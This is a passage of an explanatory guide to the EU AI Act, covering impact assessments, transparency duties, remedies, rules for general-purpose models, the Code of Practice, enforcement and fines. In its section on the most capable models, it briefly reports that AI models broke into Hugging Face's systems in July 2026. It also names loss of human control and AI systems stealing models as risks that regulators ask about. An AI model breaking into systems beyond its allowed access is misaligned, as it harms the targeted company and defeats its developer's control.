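The third and fourth answers need the most work. Suppose people with irregular earnings make up a fifth of claimants but half of the 450 people the software wrongly flagged. The software then wrongly delays about 9% of their claims and about 2% of everyone else's. An office that looked only at the overall error rate would miss this difference.

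The office must also judge how serious each risk is. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), an expert note for researchers with EU funding, offers one method. It is not official EU guidance, despite the headline of Rijo (2026), *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*. According to Rijo, the assessor rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right separately, without numerical scores or averages across rights. If the office found a small risk to privacy and a serious one to social assistance, separate ratings would show that the delays need attention first, which an average would hide by making the overall risk look moderate.

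Public authorities can also use *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and the Danish Institute for Human Rights. The guide divides the work into five phases. Mantelero (2024) set out the main elements of a template in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, two years before the Commission published its draft.

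Article 27 requires the office to describe the risks and what it will do if they occur, but doesn't require it to change anything. No authority has to approve the assessment before the office uses the software. The office must put a summary of the findings in the EU database when it registers, so a tenants' group could read it and object. Banks and insurers don't have to register their use, so their customers have no public record of the assessment.

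### Chatbots, deepfakes and hidden marks

Article 50 covers many systems that are not high-risk. It divides its duties between the company that makes a system and the organisation that uses it, and most of these duties have applied since 2 August 2026.

| Situation | Provider's duty | Deployer's duty |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot or voice assistant | Build it so that people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious | None under Article 50 |
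| AI-generated text, images, audio or video | Mark the output so that software can detect it | None, apart from the next two rows |
| A deepfake | Mark it, as above | Tell people that AI made or altered it |
| Text that informs the public about matters of public interest | Mark it, as above | Disclose the use of AI, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility |
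| Emotion recognition, or sorting people by biometric data | None under Article 50 | Tell the people exposed to it |

The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) explain these duties. A notice hidden in the terms and conditions doesn't count, according to *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The exception for obvious cases is narrow and covers, for example, a coding assistant for professional developers. An AI agent must also reveal on whose behalf it is acting.

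If an advertising agency uses a video generator to make a retired footballer look 25, the generator's maker must put a machine-readable mark in the file, and the agency must add a label that viewers can see. The agency must add this label even if the file has the hidden mark and the agency didn't mean to deceive anyone, because the test is whether the video would falsely appear authentic. If the scene is part of an obviously fictional film, the producers must still disclose the use of AI, but in a way that doesn't spoil the film.

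A call centre that uses software to detect irritation in customers' voices must tell callers by the time the software starts analysing their voices. The ban on inferring emotions at work doesn't prevent this use, but notice alone doesn't make it lawful under the GDPR.

The Commission has also published a voluntary code of practice (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Companies that sign it agree to mark most output in at least two ways, such as digitally signed information attached to the file and a watermark that people can't perceive. One method is enough for plain text, and passages under about 150 words need no watermark. Signatories must also offer a tool for detecting their own marks, in principle free of charge. By 2 February 2027 these tools must work together, so that a journalist doesn't have to try each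 company's detector in turn.

About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July. The Commission and the AI Board have judged it adequate for showing compliance, according to Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content*. Companies that don't sign must justify their own methods to the authorities.

According to the code, no single marking technique is good enough yet. Detecting AI content after someone has removed the marks remains optional, because the available tools are too unreliable. Marking will therefore help honest publishers more than it will stop fraudsters, who can strip the marks or use a model that never added any. A private person who posts a deepfake is not a deployer, so Article 50 doesn't require them to label it.

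### A rejected applicant asks why

Suppose Ana applies to the supermarket for a job as a shift manager, gets no interview, and suspects that the CV tool marked her down for a two-year break to raise a child. The Commission's 2021 draft of the Act gave people in her position no right to complain or to an explanation. Parliament pressed for both rights, which became Articles 85 and 86.

Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. The complainant doesn't have to show that the breach harmed them. The authority must take the complaint into account in its supervision, but Article 85 gives the complainant no right to an investigation, a decision or compensation.

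Data protection law gives complainants stronger rights than the AI Act does. If a data protection authority ignores a complaint or gives the complainant no news for three months, the complainant can go to court. Parliament wanted a similar right to sue supervisors under the AI Act, but the final text left it out. It is reasonable for market surveillance authorities to choose investigations by risk instead of by who complains, but a duty to tell complainants what happened to their complaints would have added little work. The EU's whistleblower law protects employees from retaliation if they report a breach, and their evidence may often be better than an outside complainant's.

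Article 86 gives Ana the right to get "clear and meaningful explanations" from the employer of the tool's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision is based on the output of a system on the Annex III list, affects her significantly and, in her view, harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies even if a recruiter made the final choice.

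A useful answer might be that the tool ranked her 212th of 300, that recruiters read only the first 40 CVs, and that recent management experience counted heavily. Ana would know from this that her career break probably mattered. But Article 86 doesn't entitle her to the other applicants' scores, the provider's bias tests or a second look at her application. It also doesn't entitle her to an explanation from the provider, who may be the only one able to say how much the break counted. The article sets no deadline for the answer.

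The right to an explanation under Article 86 may not help anyone until December 2027. It applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify them start then, although Parliament and the Council didn't postpone Article 86 itself. The right also doesn't cover AI in products such as medical devices, or cases where EU law already gives the same right.

### The criticism that people have few remedies

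Civil society organisations object that people harmed by an AI system can complain under the Act but can't obtain compensation. ENNHRI asked the Commission to require "meaningful transparency and effective remedy" in impact assessments. On this point, Article 27 only requires deployers to describe their complaint arrangements.

In September 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people claim compensation based on fault under national law. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about a high-risk system suspected of causing damage. In some cases courts could also have presumed that a company's fault had led to the system's output, unless the company showed otherwise. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

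Industry groups had argued that the directive would overlap with product liability law and create uncertainty. Axel Voss, who led Parliament's work on the directive, opposed its withdrawal. The directive was meant to address Ana's main problem, that the evidence is on other people's computers, though it wouldn't have given her a new right to compensation.

Ana's best claim is under discrimination law. EU directives forbid employers to discriminate in recruitment by sex, race or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age or sexual orientation. A penalty for career breaks can be indirect sex discrimination if it mainly affects women and the employer can't justify it. If Ana presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove there was none. The gap between men and women in the provider's bias test could be such a fact, but the Act gives her no right to see the results.

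In 2012 the Court of Justice decided a similar case, brought by Galina Meister, a software developer who had applied twice to a German company without getting an interview. The Court held that she had no right to learn whether the company had hired someone else or on what criteria, but that a refusal to give any information could help to establish a presumption of discrimination. An employer that refuses an explanation it owes under Article 86 would probably be in an even weaker position. A national equality body can also obtain the provider's test results through the market surveillance authority and ask for a technical test of the tool. Confidentiality rules limit what it can pass on to Ana.

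Data protection law could entitle her to a better explanation. The GDPR restricts significant decisions made solely by automated means and, where it allows them, usually gives people a right to human review. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a ranking if recruiters routinely read only the top 40 CVs. In a 2025 case, a phone company had refused a woman in Austria a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, an authority or court must weigh that claim against the person's right to an explanation.

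The GDPR also gives a right to compensation, including for distress. But Ana would have to prove both a breach of data protection law and actual damage, because the Court has held that a breach alone isn't enough. Awards for distress are often too small to justify an individual lawsuit.

Collective actions can spread the cost of a lawsuit over many people. The AI Act is now among the laws that approved consumer organisations can enforce under the EU's 2020 directive on representative actions. They can ask a court to stop a breach or, where the law provides for it, to order compensation. This should help people who borrow from a bank with a biased credit model. It may not help job applicants like Ana or people claiming benefits, because the directive protects consumers and it isn't obvious that either group counts. The GDPR lets non-profit organisations represent people in both groups, but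 countries differ on whether those organisations can claim compensation for them.

The revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and requires the maker to pay for damage caused by a defect, even if nobody was at fault. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence. They must presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. They must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely but would find it excessively difficult to prove, for instance because of technical complexity.

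These rules could help a patient whose tumour an AI scanner missed, because a court might presume the scanner was defective if it breached the AI Act's accuracy requirement. But the directive covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. Under its recitals, discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial loss don't trigger liability by themselves, so Ana can't use it to claim compensation for a lost job.

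Civil society's criticism is therefore overstated for physical harm, where the revised directive replaces much of what the withdrawn one would have provided. It is much stronger for decisions about recruitment, credit and benefits, which make up a large part of Annex III. People affected by these decisions have rights to equal treatment and often to compensation, but they may be unable to prove a case. The Act requires providers to create much of the evidence claimants need, so legislators could close most of this gap by letting courts order its disclosure, with protection for trade secrets.

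## Rules for general-purpose AI models

The firm that trained the language model inside the CV tool has had its own duties under Articles 51 to 56 since August 2025. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no equivalent articles.

### Why models have their own chapter

Classifying AI by its purpose works for a tool that ranks job applicants, but the provider of a language model may have no particular use in mind. Under the 2021 proposal, a company that built a ranking tool on another developer's language model would have carried all the duties for that tool, although only the model's developer knew what was in the training data.

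Legislators were still working on the proposal when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Companies soon built many products on a few models, so a fault in one model could affect every product built on it. In June 2023 Parliament voted to put binding duties on model developers.

France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules that November, in the last weeks of negotiations. In a joint paper, the three governments argued that the risks lay in how people used AI, not in the technology. They wanted developers to regulate themselves through mandatory codes of conduct and to publish a "model card" describing what each model could and couldn't do, with no penalties at first. France had Mistral and Germany had Aleph Alpha, two young companies trying to catch up with American rivals, and both governments feared that the rules would hold these companies back.

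The governments' argument is good in the case of the CV tool, whose maker can test it on real job applications. It is much weaker when a criminal uses a model to plan a cyberattack, because there is no supervised company between the model and the harm.

In December 2023 the negotiators agreed on light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for the most capable. France, Germany and Italy got the codes they wanted, which developers can use to show compliance, but the duties themselves are binding and enforced with fines.

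### What every model provider must do

According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, a model counts as general-purpose if training it took more than 10^23 computing operations and it can generate language. Article 53 gives the model's provider four duties.

The firm behind the CV tool's model must document how it trained and tested the model, and show the documentation to the authorities on request. It must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its limits and meet their own duties. The CV company might learn from this information that nobody tested the model on Polish text. EU law lets authors and publishers opt their work out of data mining, so the firm also needs a copyright policy and must detect and respect those opt-outs.

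Finally, the firm must publish a summary of its training data on a template from the AI Office. It must list the website domains it copied from most, but not individual works. A novelist could find out that the firm had copied a site that hosts her book, but not whether the book was in the data.

Providers of open-source models have fewer duties if they publish the model's parameters and let anyone use, change and share it. They lose this exemption if the model poses systemic risk.

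| Duty | Ordinary model | Open-source model | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

A company that retrains somebody else's model can become the provider of the new version. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, this normally happens only if the retraining uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The CV company would use far less than that to adapt a large model to a few thousand job applications.

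### Extra duties for the most capable models

Under Article 55, the provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it do something harmful. The provider must assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The provider must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on, because a thief who copies the model's parameters can run it without the provider's safeguards.

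It is uncertain how far these duties apply to models that a company uses only internally. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI later reported that a research model it had never released had the broadest confirmed role. The Act applies to models on the EU market and exempts research before release. But recital 97 exempts purely internal use only if it isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. A model might fail that test if it helps build its developer's next commercial product or breaks into another company's computers. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that models they keep in-house fall outside the Act.

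### The threshold of 10^25

A model belongs in the stricter group if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic sums a computer performs. Developers can estimate the figure for a language model with a simple formula:

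compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words used to train it. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve the prediction.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute | Presumed systemic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
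| Hypothetical model A | 100 billion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10^24 | No |
| Hypothetical model B | 120 billion | 15 trillion | 1.08 × 10^25 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion in use for each token, of 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No |

Model B is only a fifth larger than model A and probably not much more dangerous, but its provider has four extra duties. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Developers usually choose a model's size and data before they start training, so the notice will often be due before the model is finished.

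The provider can argue in its notification that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) says this argument must rest on the model's capabilities. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria in Annex XIII such as its size, its types of input and output, and its number of users.

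The Act's rules for classifying models don't fully match its definition of systemic risk. The definition is set out separately, in Article 3, and covers large-scale risk specific to high-impact capabilities. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that such capabilities are therefore not enough to classify a model as having systemic risk, and that the model must also pose a risk that fits the definition.

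### Why compute is a rough measure

Legislators had a sensible reason to count operations, since a developer knows the number early and models trained with more compute generally score better on tests of ability. Epoch AI, a research group, therefore calls compute a useful proxy for capability.

Training compute is becoming a worse proxy, however. DeepSeek-V3 was among the strongest open models when its Chinese developer released it in December 2024, but its training used only a third of the threshold amount of compute because the model uses a small part of its parameters for each token. Newer models also improve their answers by computing for longer after a user asks a question, which isn't part of training. In a 2025 paper, the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE) warned that compute thresholds might quickly become a poor guide to risk.

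A specialised model can also be risky with less training compute. ESM3, which designs proteins, took about 10^24 operations to train. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could still designate it, partly because it takes in and produces an unusual kind of data.

Outsiders can't easily check a developer's compute figure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that regulators rely on what developers report. When developers publish too little, Epoch AI estimates compute from a model's test scores, and these estimates are wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. In one check, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 operations for Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model whose real figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which put it on the wrong side of the Act's 10^25 threshold. An authority using this method could not reliably tell whether a model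 near the threshold was above or below it.

### A threshold nobody has moved

The threshold was meant to cover only a few models. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes the target as the most advanced models "at that point in time", which a handful of companies were then developing. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted 33 models that probably exceeded 10^25 operations and 22 more that might have. Forecasters expected between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, so a model trained with as much compute would still face the presumption today, although the best models are now far more advanced.

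*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany pressed for a higher threshold to help their own companies. Mistral stood to benefit, since Epoch AI put its Mistral Large model just over the existing threshold, at 1.1 × 10^25. Independent experts also wanted a change, including Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who helped lead work on the Code of Practice.

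The Commission can raise the threshold by delegated act, and Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. Its research centre published six studies in October 2025, some of them on compute thresholds, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). But as of April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The 2026 amendment did not change the threshold, and in late November the European Commission's *Article 51* page still listed it as 10^25.

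*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to set the threshold at 10^26 and review it regularly, but a threshold that high might have missed some of the models that legislators most wanted to cover. Epoch AI gave figures for 25 of its 33 models, and only two of those, Claude Opus 4 and Grok-3, were above 10^26. It could give no figure for OpenAI's o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most capable models of the time. If the Commission raised the threshold, it could reduce this risk by also designating models that score very highly on tests of dangerous abilities.

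### The Code of Practice

Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but gives few details. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies them. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, with contributions from nearly 1,000 participants, and the Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, more than two months late.

The Code has three chapters. The transparency chapter contains a form for documenting a model and commits signatories to answer, within 14 days, necessary questions from companies that build on the model. The copyright chapter includes measures on respecting websites' instructions to crawlers and reducing output that infringes copyright. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

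Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out the safety process. A signatory first writes a framework that explains how it will judge and control risk, including when it expects its models to reach higher levels of risk. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy. Before it releases a model, it then goes through four steps:

1. It identifies the systemic risks. It must always include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.
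2. It analyses each risk, using tests of the model, realistic scenarios and estimates of how likely and how serious the harm is.
3. It compares the results with limits that it set in advance.
4. If a risk is unacceptable, it adds safeguards and starts again.

Suppose a developer decides that a model needs stronger safeguards once it can break into a test network without help in 20% of attempts. Its new model succeeds in 30%, so the developer restricts access to the model's hacking abilities, has testers try to bypass the restrictions, and repeats the assessment. The developer may release the model only if the remaining risk is within the limits it has set for itself.

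The signatory reports the results to the AI Office and keeps monitoring the model after release. It must review its framework at least once a year, and sooner if, for example, a serious incident suggests that its safeguards are failing. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the Code also requires companies to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the process works.

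The Commission's guidance partly answers a complaint in *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) that the Code requires risk levels and measurable indicators without explaining well enough how to turn them into a working system. But the guidance covers only one of the Code's commitments and came out 15 months after the Code.

### What a signature is worth

Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, and the Code says that following it isn't conclusive proof of compliance. But the Commission and the AI Board have judged it adequate for showing compliance. The Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the Code, according to its *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). Other providers must show that their own methods are adequate.

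The Code gives providers less legal protection than a harmonised standard, which gives a presumption of conformity. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service, the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models as of October 2026, so no provider can obtain that protection.

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 early signatories. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 by September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright chapter an overreach. It must prove in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, and the large Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek aren't on the list.

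### Too much, according to industry

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Google signed the Code but worried that the rules could slow approvals and expose trade secrets.

The complaint about uncertainty is partly justified, since a company can follow the Code and still break the law. But a company that refuses to sign has even less certainty, because it has no agreed list of what to do and must persuade the Commission that its own methods are good enough.

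Meta is right that the Code is stricter than the Act on evaluation, since it normally requires independent outside evaluators, while recital 114 of the Act accepts internal testing. It is less clear whether the Code as a whole exceeds the Act. Article 56 provides for codes with detailed measures, and Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* quotes the official position that the Code helps providers meet existing duties "without creating new ones".

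Although the Commission can reply that nobody has to sign the Code, companies may find it hard to avoid in practice. Mätzler, a lawyer who has represented model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects companies either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. If the Office compares every alternative with the Code, Meta, which refused to sign, will still have to do much of what the Code requires.

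### Too little, according to safety and rights groups

Safety groups object that providers supply most of the evidence about their own models. According to Uuk, The Future Society and other organisations wrote to EU leaders in November 2026 that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results.

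The Code gives them reason to worry. In the hacking example, the developer chose the 20% limit itself. Setting it in advance stops the developer from relaxing it near a launch, but nothing in the process ensures that the limit is strict enough. A signatory may also do without outside evaluators if it can't find qualified ones, or if its model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe. It must publish summaries of its safety documents only if they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, so independent researchers may have little to examine. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information and test models itself, which makes a false declaration riskier.

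Rights groups mainly object to the Code's list of risks that providers must assess. The third draft, published in March 2025, made it optional to assess several other risks, including large-scale discrimination. Members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act protested that the drafters were narrowing a law that legislators had already agreed.

The final text is somewhat stronger. Signatories must consider risks to fundamental rights and society when they draw up their list, then decide which risks are systemic. Only the four named risks are certain to get a full analysis.

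If the language model in the CV tool tends to rate women lower, its developer could reasonably conclude that this isn't a systemic risk. The Act's definition covers only risks specific to the most advanced capabilities, and much weaker models have the same fault. The CV company is then left to deal with the problem, and from December 2027 it must test for bias in a model it didn't train and may not be able to correct.

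## Who enforces the Act and with what powers

National authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems, while the Commission, through the AI Office, has sole power over general-purpose models. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) calls this a hybrid model. From December 2027, for example, a national authority will be able to demand the CV company's bias tests, while the firm that trained the language model inside the tool already answers to the AI Office in Brussels.

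Each country must appoint a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves and monitors notified bodies. Ireland has divided market surveillance among 15 existing bodies and Cyprus has given it to one, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the appointments. A country with several market surveillance authorities names one as its single point of contact.

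| What the provider supplies | Usual supervisor |
|---|---|
| A CV tool built on another company's model | National market surveillance authority |
| AI in a medical scanner | National authority for medical devices |
| A bank's own credit model | National financial supervisor |
| Facial recognition for the police | Data protection authority or an equally independent body |
| AI for the EU's own institutions | European Data Protection Supervisor |
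| A chatbot that a developer builds on its own model | AI Office |
| AI inside a very large online platform | AI Office |
| A general-purpose model | AI Office |

### What the AI Office gained in 2026

The original Act let the AI Office supervise an AI system if the same provider had developed both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on. The 2026 amendment makes this power exclusive and extends it to cases where different companies in the same group developed the model and the system. A developer therefore can't change its supervisor by putting its model and its chatbot in separate subsidiaries.

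The AI Office also became the sole supervisor of AI systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. It therefore supervises Grok, whose sexualised images prompted the new bans, because Grok is available inside the platform X. If a small company makes an app that generates fake nudes using another developer's open-source model, a national authority supervises it.

National authorities supervise some systems even if the same company made both the system and the model. These are AI in products covered by Annex I, in critical infrastructure and in the administration of justice, and certain systems that police forces, border authorities or financial institutions provide. Most of these areas already have specialist supervisors, such as medical authorities, which know more about scanners than the AI Office does.

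The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union justify the wider powers by citing the need for coherence and the reach of these systems. A single supervisor makes sense when a chatbot and its model share the same safeguards, because two authorities would otherwise question the same engineers about the same tests.

The change does divide some cases between two supervisors. If a supermarket buys a recruitment assistant from a model developer, the AI Office supervises the developer and a national authority supervises the supermarket. A Spanish authority that suspects the developer of a breach can ask the AI Office to look into it, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers.

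### A case against the CV company

Suppose Ana, the applicant whom the supermarket rejected, complains in 2028 that the CV tool penalises career breaks. The case could go through six steps:

1. The market surveillance authority decides whether to act on her complaint. It could also start from an incident report or from its own tests.
2. It demands the technical documentation and the training and test data. It can see the source code only if it needs the code to judge compliance and other checks have not been enough.
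3. It evaluates the tool. If it finds a risk to fundamental rights, it must inform and work with the national bodies that protect those rights.
4. If the tool breaks the rules, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it, normally within 15 working days at most.
5. If the company doesn't do enough, the authority restricts or bans the tool in its own country, or takes it off the market.
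6. It can fine the company under national law, up to the ceilings in the Act.

Few companies could retrain and retest a model in 15 working days, so withdrawing the tool may be the quickest way to comply.

A national ban on an AI tool can extend to the rest of the EU. The authority that imposes the ban must tell the Commission and the other member states, which normally have three months to object. If none of them objects, every member state must take suitable action against the tool. If any of them does, the Commission decides whether the ban was justified.

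Authorities can also act against a provider that wrongly claims its system is not high-risk, such as a company that sells a CV-ranking tool as "workforce analytics". They can order the provider to meet the high-risk requirements, and fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid them. These powers are the Act's main safeguard against such claims.

### When the AI Office runs the case

If a model developer had built the recruitment tool on its own model, the AI Office would handle the case and have more powers. It can ask for information by simple request, which the company may ignore, although a false answer can bring a fine. It can also demand the information by formal decision, which the company must obey but may challenge at the Court of Justice.

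Its inspectors can enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge can check whether the inspection is arbitrary or excessive, but not whether the investigation is necessary.

Before the AI Office finds a breach, it must send the company its preliminary findings. The company can offer commitments, such as regular outside tests for bias, and the Office can make them binding and close the case. If a company defies an order, the Office can impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. For a company with annual turnover of €50 billion, that is nearly €7 million a day. The Office must publish its decisions and can recover its costs from a company that broke the rules.

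Cases about the models themselves follow different articles. The AI Office can request information, test a model through an interface or by examining its source code, and require the provider to reduce a risk. As a last resort, it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing to supply information can bring a fine by itself. These articles don't let the Office enter premises, though such a power would be of little use against a developer whose engineers and computers are in California.

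### How large a fine can be

Article 99 sets three ceilings for fines, each with a fixed amount and a percentage of worldwide annual turnover. The higher of the two applies to most companies, but the lower applies to small and medium-sized firms.

| Company and turnover | Banned practice: 7% or €35 million | Most other listed breaches: 3% or €15 million | False information: 1% or €7.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
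| Small firm, €20 million | €1.4 million | €0.6 million | €0.2 million |
| Small mid-cap, €120 million | €35 million | €3.6 million | €1.2 million |
| Larger firm, €300 million | €35 million | €15 million | €7.5 million |
| Very large firm, €50 billion | €3.5 billion | €1.5 billion | €500 million |

A small mid-cap is a company too large to count as a small or medium-sized firm, with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. The 2026 amendment gave these companies the lower ceiling on fines for ordinary breaches and false information, but not for banned practices.

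This creates a sharp jump in the maximum fine. A firm with 240 employees and a turnover of €50 million can be fined at most €3.5 million for a banned practice. If it grows to 260 employees and becomes a mid-cap, the maximum rises to €35 million, even if its turnover has not risen. Parliament and the Council wanted to smooth the transition to mid-cap status, but they did not do so for this fine. The jump does little harm to a company that stays well away from the banned practices, but the limits of some bans are unclear.

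Small developers of general-purpose models do not get the lower cap on fines that other small companies get. Article 101 lets the Commission fine any provider of these models up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A start-up with a turnover of €20 million could in theory be fined three-quarters of that, while a maker of CV tools of the same size risks at most €0.6 million. The Commission is unlikely to go that far because it must keep fines proportionate.

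Penalties also depend on who supervises the company. For some duties, including those on AI literacy and fundamental rights impact assessments, Article 99 sets no ceiling and leaves the penalty to national law. If the AI Office supervises the company, the fine for breaching any applicable duty can reach 3% of turnover. Each country decides to what extent it will fine its own public bodies, so a benefits office that uses a biased system might be fined in one country but not in another.

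### Countries without an authority

Governments had until 2 August 2025 to appoint their authorities. Marcelin reports that by March 2026 the Commission's list of single points of contact covered eight of the 27 countries. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* shows that three of the eight, in Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain, were still awaiting final national adoption.

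That list made the position look slightly worse than it was. It omitted Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta, all of which the Future of Life Institute counts among the countries that had appointed both kinds of authority. The institute's June 2026 count is more useful.

| Position on 17 June 2026 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Both kinds of authority appointed | 9 |
| Draft law, announcement or only one authority | 12 |
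| No authority appointed | 6 |

Of the EU's six largest economies, only Italy was in the first row. Germany, France, Spain, the Netherlands and Poland were in the second row, although Spain has had a specialised AI agency since 2023. Austria and Belgium were among the six countries with no authority.

Because the high-risk rules were postponed, these governments have until December 2027 to prepare for the largest part of the work. But the bans and the transparency duties already apply. If an employer in a country without an authority uses software to read its workers' emotions, the workers may have nobody to complain to under the Act.

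The gap also weakens the authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies. All 27 countries have named theirs, but since the 2026 amendment these authorities must request a provider's AI Act documents through the market surveillance authority. In a country without one, an equality body must rely on whatever powers it has under other laws.

Appointing an authority doesn't guarantee its independence. The Act requires authorities to work impartially and without bias, but Hungary made its minister for enterprise development the market surveillance authority. A minister whose job is to help companies grow may hesitate to take their products off the market.

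If a government misses the deadline, the Commission can start infringement proceedings, which may end at the Court of Justice. These proceedings often take years, so they are a poor way to get an authority running by the end of 2027.

### The AI Office's staff

According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the unit that would evaluate the most advanced models had 36 people in July 2026. The AI Office is larger, but this unit has to understand the models well enough to challenge their developers. Even the 33 models that Epoch AI had counted by mid-2025 would be about one for each member of the unit.

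The AI Office has a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, and a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The panel may alert the Office to a dangerous model, but its members have other jobs and can't replace permanent staff. The Office can also appoint outside auditors.

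Parliament and the Council recognised that the AI Office would need more resources when they gave it more systems to supervise. Article 64 now requires "adequate resources" for enforcement, and a recital calls for enough permanent staff with technical expertise. Neither gives a number, and both leave the decision to the EU's normal budget process, so the Office has a legal argument for more staff but no guarantee of getting them.

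### The first requests for information

The AI Office gained its powers over model providers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing the models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor the models' use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. These companies had not published the required summary of their training data or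 had not answered earlier informal questions.

More than 30 companies still needed a formal letter a year after the duties began, which suggests that many had not taken the duties very seriously while the Commission couldn't impose fines. Some may not have had to comply yet, since models released before August 2025 have until August 2027.

### The Hugging Face intrusion as a test of the Act

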